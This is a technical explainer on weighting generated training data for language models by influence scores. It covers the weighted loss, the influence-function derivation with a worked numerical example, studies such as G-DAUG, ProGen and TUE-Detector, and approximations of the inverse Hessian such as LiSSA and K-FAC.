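# Weighting generated training data by influence: why it is hard for large language models, and what is used instead

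## Generated training data and the choice of weights

Generated training data, or synthetic data, are training examples that a language model has written or labelled. Developers use them because human-written examples are slow and expensive to collect. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points to Alpaca, a 2023 project that showed that instructions from a stronger model could replace human ones, though a model trained on such data also picks up the generator's errors. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), large collections of training instructions now routinely mix human and model text.

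Some generated text improves the model that trains on it, and some makes it worse. One response is data weighting, in which the developer multiplies each example's contribution to training by a number, its sample weight, so that good examples count for more and bad ones for less. Weighting by influence sets that number from an estimate of how the example changes the trained model's performance on a small set of trusted examples. This is hard to do for a model with billions of parameters.

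### Loss, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Practitioners also call the parameters "weights", but they are different from sample weights, which apply to the data. The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and the loss for the example is the average over its tokens. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

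Training lowers the loss in many small steps. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. Adam, a common choice for language models, also keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and its square, and uses them to give each parameter its own step size.

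A model first trains on a very large body of general text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then trains on a smaller set of instructions paired with responses. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes this stage as tuning the model to mimic the desired responses. Flawed responses are a problem because the loss rewards mimicking them too.

Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each large parameter matrix $W$, adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only $B$ and $A$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of rank 16 have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many.

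### How generated examples go wrong

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) lists nine defects of training data, including low quality, redundancy and a mismatch between the training text and the text the model later processes. Generated data has all of these defects, in ways that need rather different remedies.

The most obvious defect in generated training data is a wrong answer. A dataset card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, documents errors in an early set of generated instructions. One item gives the median of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 as 5, when it is 4.5. By the card's estimate, about 80% of the set's mathematics problems had incorrect answers. Newer pipelines are much more accurate but still make mistakes. For *X-Coder* (2026), a project that generates programming tasks with solutions and tests, reviewers checked 150 tasks by hand and found that 12.7% of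 the reference solutions were wrong.

Wrong labels can also come from the way the developer prompts the generator. *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (2022), which introduced a weighting method called SunGen, prompted a small model for a film review "in positive sentiment" and stored the result with the label "positive". Whenever the model wrote a negative review instead, the label was wrong.

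How much harm such errors do is not fully settled. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect data in coding, finance, health and law, and found that even 10% to 25% incorrect data sharply reduced performance in the domain. But *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports almost no correlation between a model's accuracy after fine-tuning and its accuracy after a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Some faulty reasoning steps may therefore be tolerable if that stage follows. The paper leaves larger models and harder datasets to future work, so the harm is still worth measuring.

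Redundancy is harder to see, because each example may be fine on its own. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked models from different companies for a metaphor involving time. Google's Gemma 2 answered "Time is a river, relentlessly flowing, carrying us all downstream", and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 also described a river with a current. The first such sentence in a training set may teach the model something, but the three-hundredth mostly reinforces a tendency it already has.

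Time is an extreme case, however. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found it among the least diverse topics they examined, and they argue that much of the measured sameness arises only because the answers address the same prompt. Redundancy of any extent still matters for weighting, because the value of a river metaphor depends on how many others the set contains, and a check that looks at one example at a time can't detect that.

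Generated text can also drift, meaning that it differs systematically from what real people write. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who had the same service problems to resolve. A simulated customer typically opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and the date of purchase, while a real one writes something like "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". Fact-checking would not catch this difference, because nothing in the simulated message is false. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of the human ones.

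Zhou and colleagues studied simulators as a way to test customer service agents. The simulators made the agents look better than they should, with success in up to 77.8% of tasks, compared with 63.6% with people. An agent trained on such simulated conversations would presumably get little practice with vague requests. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real and simulated users, for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Drift can even change what a model learns. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) gives the example of a classifier meant to pick out claims worth checking. If all the unimportant claims in its training set are generated, it may learn to recognize generated text instead.

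Generated data has benefits as well as these defects, and the balance varies by task. In *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained one text classifier on more than 3,000 generated examples and another on only 200 to 400 real ones. The classifier trained on generated data was slightly less accurate on financial sentiment (77.4% against 78.1%) and on recognizing paraphrases (72.0% against 73.2%). It was far more accurate on irony in tweets (76.9% against 62.5%), a gain that would have been lost by discarding all generated data.

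### The weighted loss

Suppose that there are $n$ training examples and that $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Ordinary training minimizes the plain sum or average of these losses. Weighted training minimizes

$$L_w(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

A weight of 1 leaves an example's contribution unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes the example. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, $w_i$ also multiplies the example's contribution to the gradient at each step. The ratios between weights matter more than their overall scale. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling the step size under SGD, and has almost no effect under Adam, which divides each gradient by its typical size.

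Filtering is the special case in which every $w_i$ is either 0 or 1. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, and adds that choosing the proportions of a mixture, say of web text and code, amounts to giving every example from the same source the same weight. It also notes that a filter can save computation by dropping an example before the model processes it, whereas an example with a weight of 0.3 takes as much computation to process as one with a weight of 1.

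Graded weights let a doubtful example contribute a little. A filter needs a threshold, so it can give one example full influence and a nearly identical one none. Many generated examples are also good in some ways and bad in others, such as a correct solution in a stilted style. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026), which weights whole generated conversations, objects that filtering discards useful signal and usually relies on a stronger model as judge.

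The weights can themselves cause problems by putting too much emphasis on too few examples. Verma and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i \tilde w_i^2$, where the $\tilde w_i$ are the weights rescaled to sum to one. A thousand equally weighted examples have an effective sample size of 1,000. If ten of them take half of the total weight, the effective sample size falls to about 40, and the quirks of those ten affect the model much more.

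The effect of a weight depends on the model as well as the example. A weight of 2 acts roughly like a second copy, so experiments with repeated examples give some idea of this effect. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they asked the model for metaphors about time, 48% of its answers still involved a river. A single copy was enough to reinforce a metaphor the model already favoured, while an implausible one took hold only after five to seven copies, and someone reading the examples could not have guessed those numbers.

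### Choosing the weights

A developer cannot choose the weights by minimizing the training loss $L_w$ over both the weights and the parameters, because setting every weight to zero would minimize it. If the weights must sum to one, the minimum puts all the weight on whichever examples the model finds easiest to predict, and repetitive generated text is very easy to predict. SunGen tested a milder version of this approach, in which the weights were judged by the ordinary loss on generated data. Accuracy on Yelp restaurant reviews fell from 84.95% without weighting to 83.90%. SunGen's own method avoids the need for trusted data by judging the weights with a loss that tolerates wrong labels, but such a loss offers no obvious protection against drift.

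The usual solution is a validation set, a small collection of trusted examples on which the model does not train. The model's average loss on this set, $L_{\text{val}}$, is the validation loss. The set can be far smaller than the training data because it is used only to evaluate the model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 expert comparisons of chatbot answers to weight a training set of about 155,000. The validation set defines what counts as a good example, so if it holds only coding questions, a good history lesson will look useless. Thousands of adjustable weights can also fit chance features of a small validation set, so Driss and colleagues keep a separate set of examples for the final test.

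The goal is then to find the weights

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(w)\big),$$

where $\theta(w)$ stands for the parameters that result from training on $L_w$. This is a bilevel optimization problem, with one minimization inside another: the inner one trains the model and the outer one adjusts the weights. Authors differ over what $\theta(w)$ is exactly. Verma and colleagues write it as the true minimum of the weighted loss. For Driss and colleagues it is wherever the training procedure stands after a fixed number of steps from a given start, which is closer to practice, as developers rarely train a large model all the way to a minimum.

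Driss and colleagues call solving the problem outright computationally infeasible, and a look at trial and error shows why. The natural experiment is to remove one example, retrain, and see what happens to the validation loss. The resulting change is the example's leave-one-out effect,

$$\Delta_i = L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(w_i = 0)\big) - L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(\text{all weights } 1)\big).$$

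If $\Delta_i$ is negative, the model does better without example $i$. Measuring the effect for all $n$ examples takes $n$ retrainings on top of the original run. If each run took, say, ten minutes, one machine would need almost three years for the 155,577 comparisons in the largest human-labelled set that Driss and colleagues use. The real time would be longer, because removing one example changes the validation loss so little that the random order of the batches can easily hide the effect, so each measurement would need several repeats.

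To reduce computation, Kuo and colleagues considered taking a single optimizer step for each generated example instead of fully retraining the model. They rejected this as infeasible too, because it still produces one updated model per example, and each model must be evaluated on all the trusted data.

Even a complete table of leave-one-out effects would not determine the best weights. If a set contains two copies of the same useful example, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both look worthless, but removing both hurts the model. Finding the best filter with certainty would require comparing up to $2^n$ subsets of $n$ examples, and graded weights allow infinitely many more combinations.

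Practical methods therefore approximate the problem or replace it with an easier one. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate how the validation loss would respond to a small change in each example's weight. Other methods adjust the weights during training based on their effect over the next few steps, or compute exact derivatives through the entire training run. Methods that need less computation compare an example's probability under real and generated text, or use its loss or its similarity to trusted data, without estimating how training on it would affect the model. A developer can also give all synthetic data one shared weight, partly to guard against model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from the output of earlier models. Finally, a developer can leave the weights alone and change the generator so that it produces more useful examples.

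## How an influence function turns validation loss into a weight

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to find observations that distort a regression, mostly in very small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. Its formula approximates each example's leave-one-out effect without retraining.

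### Deriving the score

Start from ordinary training, in which every example has a weight of 1, and write the training loss as an average:

$$\bar L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta).$$

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize it. Now add a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the loss on example $i$ and minimize again:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \bar L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

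The average already contains $1/n$ of $\ell_i$, so this changes the example's weight from 1 to $1 + n\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ doubles the weight, and $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes the example.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla \bar L(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives

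$$\big[\nabla^2 \bar L(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)\big]\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the second term in the bracket vanishes. With $H = \nabla^2 \bar L(\hat\theta)$, the rate at which the parameters move is

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

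The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a model with $p$ parameters it is a $p \times p$ matrix, and the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which the slope along parameter $j$ changes as parameter $k$ moves. In a direction of high curvature, the training loss rises steeply as the parameters leave the minimum. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian shrinks the parameters' movement in such directions and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.

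The chain rule then converts the movement of the parameters into a change in validation loss:

$$s_i = \frac{dL_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence score. A positive score means that giving the example more weight would raise the validation loss, so the example is harmful, and a negative score means that it helps. Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is $\Delta_i \approx -s_i/n$. Some papers use the opposite sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, defines the score as minus this derivative, so a positive value marks an example that supports the model's prediction.

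The product $H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the same for every training example, so a developer can compute it once. Scoring each example then requires only its gradient and one dot product.

The inverse Hessian strongly affects which examples look harmful. Koh and Liang showed this with a small classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, and every image of a 1 appeared to hurt. But many of the harmful images were 7s that looked so different from the test image that they made the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

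In another experiment, Koh and Liang used influence scores to trace an error to four patients among about 20,000. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the data. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The learned coefficients did not reveal this, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature for being a child.

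### What the derivation assumes

The derivation needs three assumptions. The parameters must be at a minimum of the training loss, so that the gradient there is zero. The training loss must be twice differentiable and strictly convex (curving upward in every direction), which guarantees a single minimum and an invertible Hessian. The change in weight must be infinitesimal, because the score is a derivative.

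Neural networks violate the first two assumptions, and removing an example violates the third. Koh and Liang therefore compared the predictions with the results of retraining. For a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of digits, the two matched closely. They also tested a convolutional network that had not reached a minimum. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86, but this network had only 2,616 parameters, and the predictions have further errors for much larger networks.

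### A worked example

A model with one parameter shows both what the score gets right and where it goes wrong. Take three training points, 1, 2 and 6, and fit a single number $\theta$ to them, with half the squared error as the loss:

$$\ell_i(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x_i)^2.$$

The best fit is the mean, $\hat\theta = 3$. Let the validation set be a single target of 2, so the validation loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(3-2)^2 = 0.5$.

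The gradient of each loss is $\theta - x_i$, and its second derivative is 1, so $H = 1$. The validation gradient is $3 - 2 = 1$, and the gradient for the point 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$. Its score is therefore $-(1)(1)(-3) = +3$, which marks it as harmful. The same calculation gives the following scores for the other points.

| Point | Influence score | Predicted change in validation loss on removal | True change on removal |
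|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +0.67 | +1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.33 | +0.625 |
| 6 | +3 | −1.0 | −0.375 |

The scores have the correct signs and order. They also show that the point 1 is more helpful than the point 2, because it does more to offset the pull of the 6. Comparing each point with the target would miss this, since 2 matches the target exactly.

The predicted sizes of the changes are inaccurate. For the point 6, the formula predicts that removal will lower the validation loss by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, which is impossible for a squared error. Removing the point actually changes the mean to 1.5 and lowers the loss by 0.375, to 0.125.

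Two errors produce this gap. First, the formula predicts that the parameter moves by −1.0, from 3 to 2, when it actually moves by −1.5. Removing a point also removes its share of the curvature, so the parameter moves further. The bracket in the derivation becomes $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$, and dividing by $\tfrac{2}{3}$ instead of 1 turns −1.0 into −1.5. The formula misses this because it evaluates the bracket at $\varepsilon = 0$.

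The other error comes from treating the validation loss as a straight line. Its slope at 3 is 1, so a move of −1.0 appears to lower the loss by 1.0. But the curve flattens as the fit approaches the target, so moving from 3 to 2 lowers the loss by only 0.5. The true move continues past the target to 1.5, where the loss rises back to 0.125.

Both errors shrink when each example is a small part of the training set. If one point is removed from a mean of $n$ points, the mean moves $n/(n-1)$ times as far as predicted, which is 1.5 times for three points and 1.001 times for a thousand. The errors grow again when a developer removes or reweights thousands of examples at once, because the combined change is no longer small.

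### From scores to weights

The score $s_i$ is the slope of the validation loss with respect to $\varepsilon$. Since the weight is $w_i = 1 + n\varepsilon$, the slope with respect to the weight is $s_i/n$. The slope shows whether to raise or lower the weight but not by how much, so every method needs a rule for turning scores into weights.

The simplest rule is to drop every example with a positive score. In the worked example this removes the 6 and lowers the validation loss from 0.5 to 0.125.

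At an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the training examples add up to zero, so their scores do too, as −2, −1 and +3 do here. Unless every score is zero, some must be positive, which marks those examples as harmful even if the training set contains no mistakes. A positive score means that the validation loss would fall if the example counted for a little less, so it isn't evidence of an error.

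Another rule uses the size of the score as well as its sign. It reverses the signs so that helpful examples have positive values, sets the negative values to zero, and rescales the result so that the average weight is 1:

$$w_i = n\,\frac{\max(-s_i,\,0)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max(-s_k,\,0)}.$$

The three points get weights of 2, 1 and 0, which average 1, so the developer can keep the same step size. Their weighted mean is 1.33 and the validation loss is 0.22, which is better than no weighting but worse than dropping the 6. The rule doubles the weight of the 1 because that point helped offset the 6, but it also removes the 6. It can also discard harmless data, since an example the model has already learned has a gradient near zero and therefore a weight near zero.

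A more careful approach takes repeated small steps. The developer changes each weight slightly,

$$w_i \leftarrow \max(0,\; w_i - \eta\, s_i),$$

fits the model again, computes new scores, and repeats. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step gives weights of 1.2, 1.1 and 0.7, a fit of 2.53 and a validation loss of 0.14. After the second step the fit is 2.27 and the loss is 0.035. Further steps bring the fit to the target of 2, where the 6 has a quarter of the weight of the 1. So the "harmful" point has a use after all, because without it the fit would be too low. Neither of the one-shot rules can find this solution, but the repeated steps require a new fit each time, which is trivial for a mean and very expensive for a language model.

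A weight can also apply to part of an example. In *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied training labels that combine the votes of several programs, such as keyword rules or existing models. They split each example's loss into one term for every program and every possible label, and scored each term separately. A developer can then discard one program's bad vote on an example and keep the rest. Removing harmful terms improved test loss by 13% to 24% more than ordinary influence scores did.

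### Early uses on generated data

Influence scores were used to select generated text well before today's chatbots. In *Generative Data Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*, Yang, Malaviya and colleagues (2020) introduced G-DAUG, which used GPT-2 to write multiple-choice questions. They computed the influence scores with RoBERTa-large, a text-understanding model with about 355 million parameters, which was also the model they trained.

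A newly generated question is not yet in the training set, so its weight starts at 0. Adding it at full weight corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1/n$, and the predicted change in validation loss is $+s_i/n$. G-DAUG discarded every question with a positive predicted change. It then trained RoBERTa on the remaining questions before the human-written ones, so that the human data could correct errors learned from the generated data.

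The clearest gain came on WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a blank that the model must fill with one of two names or nouns. Yang and colleagues selected 127,478 questions, about a third of a generated pool of 380,700. Scoring took about 8.3 hours on one graphics processor. Accuracy was 74.4% after training on the selected questions, 71.7% with an equally large random sample and 73.1% with the whole pool.

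Across four benchmarks the advantage was much smaller. The average test score was 74.2 without generated data, 75.6 with random selection and 75.8 with influence-based selection. Influence-based selection had a larger lead on the validation sets, 79.3 against 78.3, but most of it did not carry over to new questions. Yang and colleagues expected the larger lead on the validation sets because the method picks examples for their effect on validation loss.

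G-DAUG's influence filter also missed redundancy because it scored each candidate separately. When Yang and colleagues then selected from the filtered examples for varied vocabulary, the average test score rose to 76.2. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the filter probably hurt performance by leaving an unbalanced mix of labels.

*PROGEN* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tried to train sentiment classifiers without human-labelled data. Its method, ProGen, used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 to generate positive and negative reviews as training data. The classifiers were small by current standards, one with 66 million parameters and the other with about 7 million. The validation set was also generated, so some of its labels were wrong.

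Wrong validation labels are dangerous because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is largest when the model gives the label a low probability. ProGen therefore computed the validation gradient with reverse cross-entropy, which for a single label is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the label. This loss has an upper limit, and it barely changes with the model's logits when $p$ is close to zero. For a classifier with two classes, the gradient with respect to the logits is about twice as large for a label with a probability of 1% as for one with a probability of 50% under cross-entropy, but about 25 times smaller under reverse cross-entropy. A validation label with a very low probability thus has little effect on the scores. The drawback is that this also applies to correct labels on difficult reviews.

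ProGen used its scores to choose examples for the generator to imitate, rather than turning them into weights. After every 1,000 new reviews, it trained the classifier, scored a sample of up to 10,000 reviews and kept the 50 most helpful. It then placed a few of these in GPT-2's prompt, an early case of using influence to change the generator. Ye and colleagues did this for only half of the new reviews, because constant feedback made the reviews too similar.

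With 100,000 generated reviews, the larger classifier's average accuracy on five human-written test sets rose from 82.9% without feedback to 86.5% with it. Much of this gain came from putting generated reviews in the prompt at all, even randomly chosen ones. On reviews of electronics, accuracy was 85.4% with no examples in the prompt, 87.9% with randomly chosen reviews, 87.7% with reviews chosen by ordinary influence scores and 89.0% with reviews chosen by noise-tolerant scores. On the two other datasets in this comparison, the noise-tolerant scores beat random choice by 0.4 and 1.4 points. Ordinary influence scores beat random choice on only one of the three datasets, so the usefulness of the scores depended on the validation loss used to compute them.

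### Weights in a fine-tuning loss

*TUE-Detector* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) uses influence scores as weights to fine-tune a language model with 7 billion parameters to recognize AI-generated videos. Each weighted example is a written record of an investigation, which the paper calls a trajectory. In each trajectory, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 looks at 16 frames of a video, calls analysis tools that measure things like sudden jumps in brightness, comments on their output and judges the video real or fake.

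All 4,034 trajectories end with the correct verdict because GPT-5.4 had to try again when it got one wrong, but the reasoning can still be poor. In one trajectory with a low weight, GPT-5.4 first calls a video of a chess tournament fake because the players' bodies merge with the board. It then says the same scene is physically plausible and the video is real, before returning to "fake" without explaining why. A filter that checks only the verdict would keep this example at full weight.

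Wu and colleagues set aside 402 trajectories for validation and scored the other 3,632. They computed the scores only for the LoRA parameters, converted them to weights with the clipping rule above, and repeated the scoring every three epochs (passes through the training data). GPT-5.4 also wrote the validation trajectories, so the scores favor examples that help the model imitate GPT-5.4 on other videos, and they can't reveal a flaw common to all of GPT-5.4's reasoning.

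After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the detector reached an average accuracy of 96.90% on videos from 19 generators. The same pipeline without weights reached 95.70%. Weights based on each trajectory's loss gave 95.63%, and weights based on quality ratings from GPT-5.4 gave 92.58%.

An improvement of 1.2 points is encouraging, but the comparison gives only one result per variant, with no measure of variation between runs. Changing only the damping strength moved accuracy by more than half a point. It is also odd that the quality ratings did so much harm, since they ran from 1 to 10 and never removed an example entirely. Either GPT-5.4's ratings of its own output are very inaccurate, or results vary a lot between runs.

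The evidence for repeated scoring is even weaker. Wu and colleagues report 95.58% when they computed the scores only once, slightly worse than with no weighting. But all three figures in that row are identical to those for an unrelated variant that changes how the system evaluates its tools, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

The detector is far larger than the models that G-DAUG and ProGen scored, but the scores cover only its 80.7 million LoRA parameters. The Hessian for these parameters alone would still have about 6.5 quadrillion entries. Wu and colleagues call the standard calculation infeasible and use an approximation that doesn't require building the matrix.

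## Inverting the curvature of a large model

The influence score contains the inverse of the Hessian, and for a large language model that matrix is far too big to store. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, or about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. At two bytes each, the entries would fill roughly 100 exabytes, while the parameters fit into 14 gigabytes. The number of operations needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. For this model, that comes to about $3.4 \times 10^{29}$ operations, which would take a processor that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second about 11 million years.

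Computing the score requires only the inverse Hessian multiplied by the validation gradient, $H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{val}}$. This inverse-Hessian-vector product has 7 billion entries, one for each model parameter.

### Solving by repeated multiplication

Multiplying a vector by the Hessian is much easier than multiplying it by the inverse. The product $Hu$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $u$, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

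$$Hu \approx \frac{\nabla \bar L(\hat\theta + \delta u) - \nabla \bar L(\hat\theta)}{\delta}$$

for a small number $\delta$. Automatic differentiation gives the exact product at a similar cost. Neither calculation ever builds the matrix.

A developer can use such products to solve $Hx = v$ for $x$, where $v$ is the validation gradient. If every curvature is positive, the solution is the lowest point of the bowl-shaped function $\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x - v^\top x$, whose slope is $Hx - v$. The developer can then find $x$ by taking steps that lower this function.

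The conjugate gradient method picks each new direction so that moving along it does not undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic it needs at most as many steps as there are parameters, and it usually reaches a good approximation much sooner. But later steps preserve earlier progress only if every step uses the same matrix, so each step requires a pass over the entire training set. With small random batches, the matrix changes from step to step and the method works poorly.

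Koh and Liang therefore used LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, which works with small batches. It rests on the geometric series $1/h = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$, which holds for any number $h$ between 0 and 2. The version for matrices repeats the update

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,(\tilde H x - v),$$

where $\tilde H$ is the Hessian on a fresh batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. Along a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha h$.

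This makes LiSSA slow wherever the loss is nearly flat. Suppose the steepest direction has a curvature of 1, a flat one has a curvature of 0.001, and the step size is 0.9. Starting from zero, the steep part of the answer is 99.9% complete after three steps, while the flat part is only 9% complete after a hundred and needs about 2,560 to reach 90%. A step size large enough to fix this would make the steep direction diverge. Even at 0.9, a batch with a curvature of 3 in the steep direction multiplies the error there by −1.7.

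Stopping early distorts the answer. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping after $J$ steps is roughly equivalent to adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to every curvature. After a hundred steps in the example above, this addition is 0.011, eleven times the flat direction's true curvature.

LiSSA often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient on the same batch. Five thousand steps with eight examples each would require at least as much compute as 40,000 single-example gradients. That is a lot of compute, but feasible for a developer who weights data by a single average validation loss, because LiSSA then solves for only one vector. It becomes a serious problem when the developer wants separate scores for hundreds of validation examples, recomputes the scores often, or has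 to try several step sizes first.

### Gauss–Newton curvature and damping

Negative curvature is a more basic obstacle. If $h$ is below zero, $1 - \alpha h$ is greater than 1 and the error grows at every step. A true minimum has no negative curvature, but developers usually stop training before the model reaches one.

The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. Let $u_i$ be the model's outputs on example $i$, which for a language model are the logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities. The Hessian then splits into two parts:

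$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top C_i J_i}_{G} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k r_{ik}\,\nabla^2 u_{ik}.$$

Here $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, $C_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $r_{ik}$ is the slope of the loss with respect to output $k$. The matrix $G$ is the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters. The remaining sum accounts for the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and the Gauss–Newton approximation drops it. That sum is small when the model fits its training examples almost perfectly, because the slopes $r_{ik}$ are then close to zero.

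Each eigenvalue of $G$ is the curvature along one of the matrix's principal directions. Cross-entropy loss never curves downward in the logits, so no eigenvalue is negative, but some can be zero because a large model has many directions in which its parameters can move without changing any output on the training data. Damping removes the zeros by replacing $G$ with $G + \lambda I$, which adds a small positive constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. The inverse then multiplies a direction with curvature $h$ by $1/(h+\lambda)$ instead of $1/h$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a direction with a curvature of 1 is almost unaffected, while the multiplier for a curvature of 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to 99. Damping also changes what the score estimates, because it acts like a penalty on moving the parameters away from their trained values.

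### One layer at a time

$G + \lambda I$ is well behaved but still has $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) replaces it with matrices small enough to invert directly. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training.

K-FAC first treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block of the curvature matrix per layer. A linear layer multiplies its input $a$ by a parameter matrix $W$ to produce $z = Wa$. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $g a^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to $z$, so the vectors $a$ and $g$ determine every entry of the layer's gradient.

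The exact block of $G$ averages products of these entries over the data. K-FAC approximates it by averaging the inputs and the output gradients separately:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$ to form a large matrix. To estimate $A$ and $S$, the developer runs text through the model, samples a next token at each position from the model's own predictions, and computes gradients as if the samples were the correct answers. Using the real tokens instead would produce a less suitable matrix.

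The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. If $V$ is the layer's part of the validation gradient, arranged in the same shape as $W$, multiplying it by the inverse curvature gives $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, a typical size in a model with 7 billion parameters, the savings are enormous:

| Matrix for one layer | Size | Entries |
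|---|---|---|
| Parameters $W$ | 11,008 × 4,096 | 45 million |
| Exact curvature block | 45 million × 45 million | 2 quadrillion |
| Input factor $A$ | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
| Output-gradient factor $S$ | 11,008 × 11,008 | 121 million |

Inverting the two factors takes about 65 billion times fewer operations than inverting the exact block.

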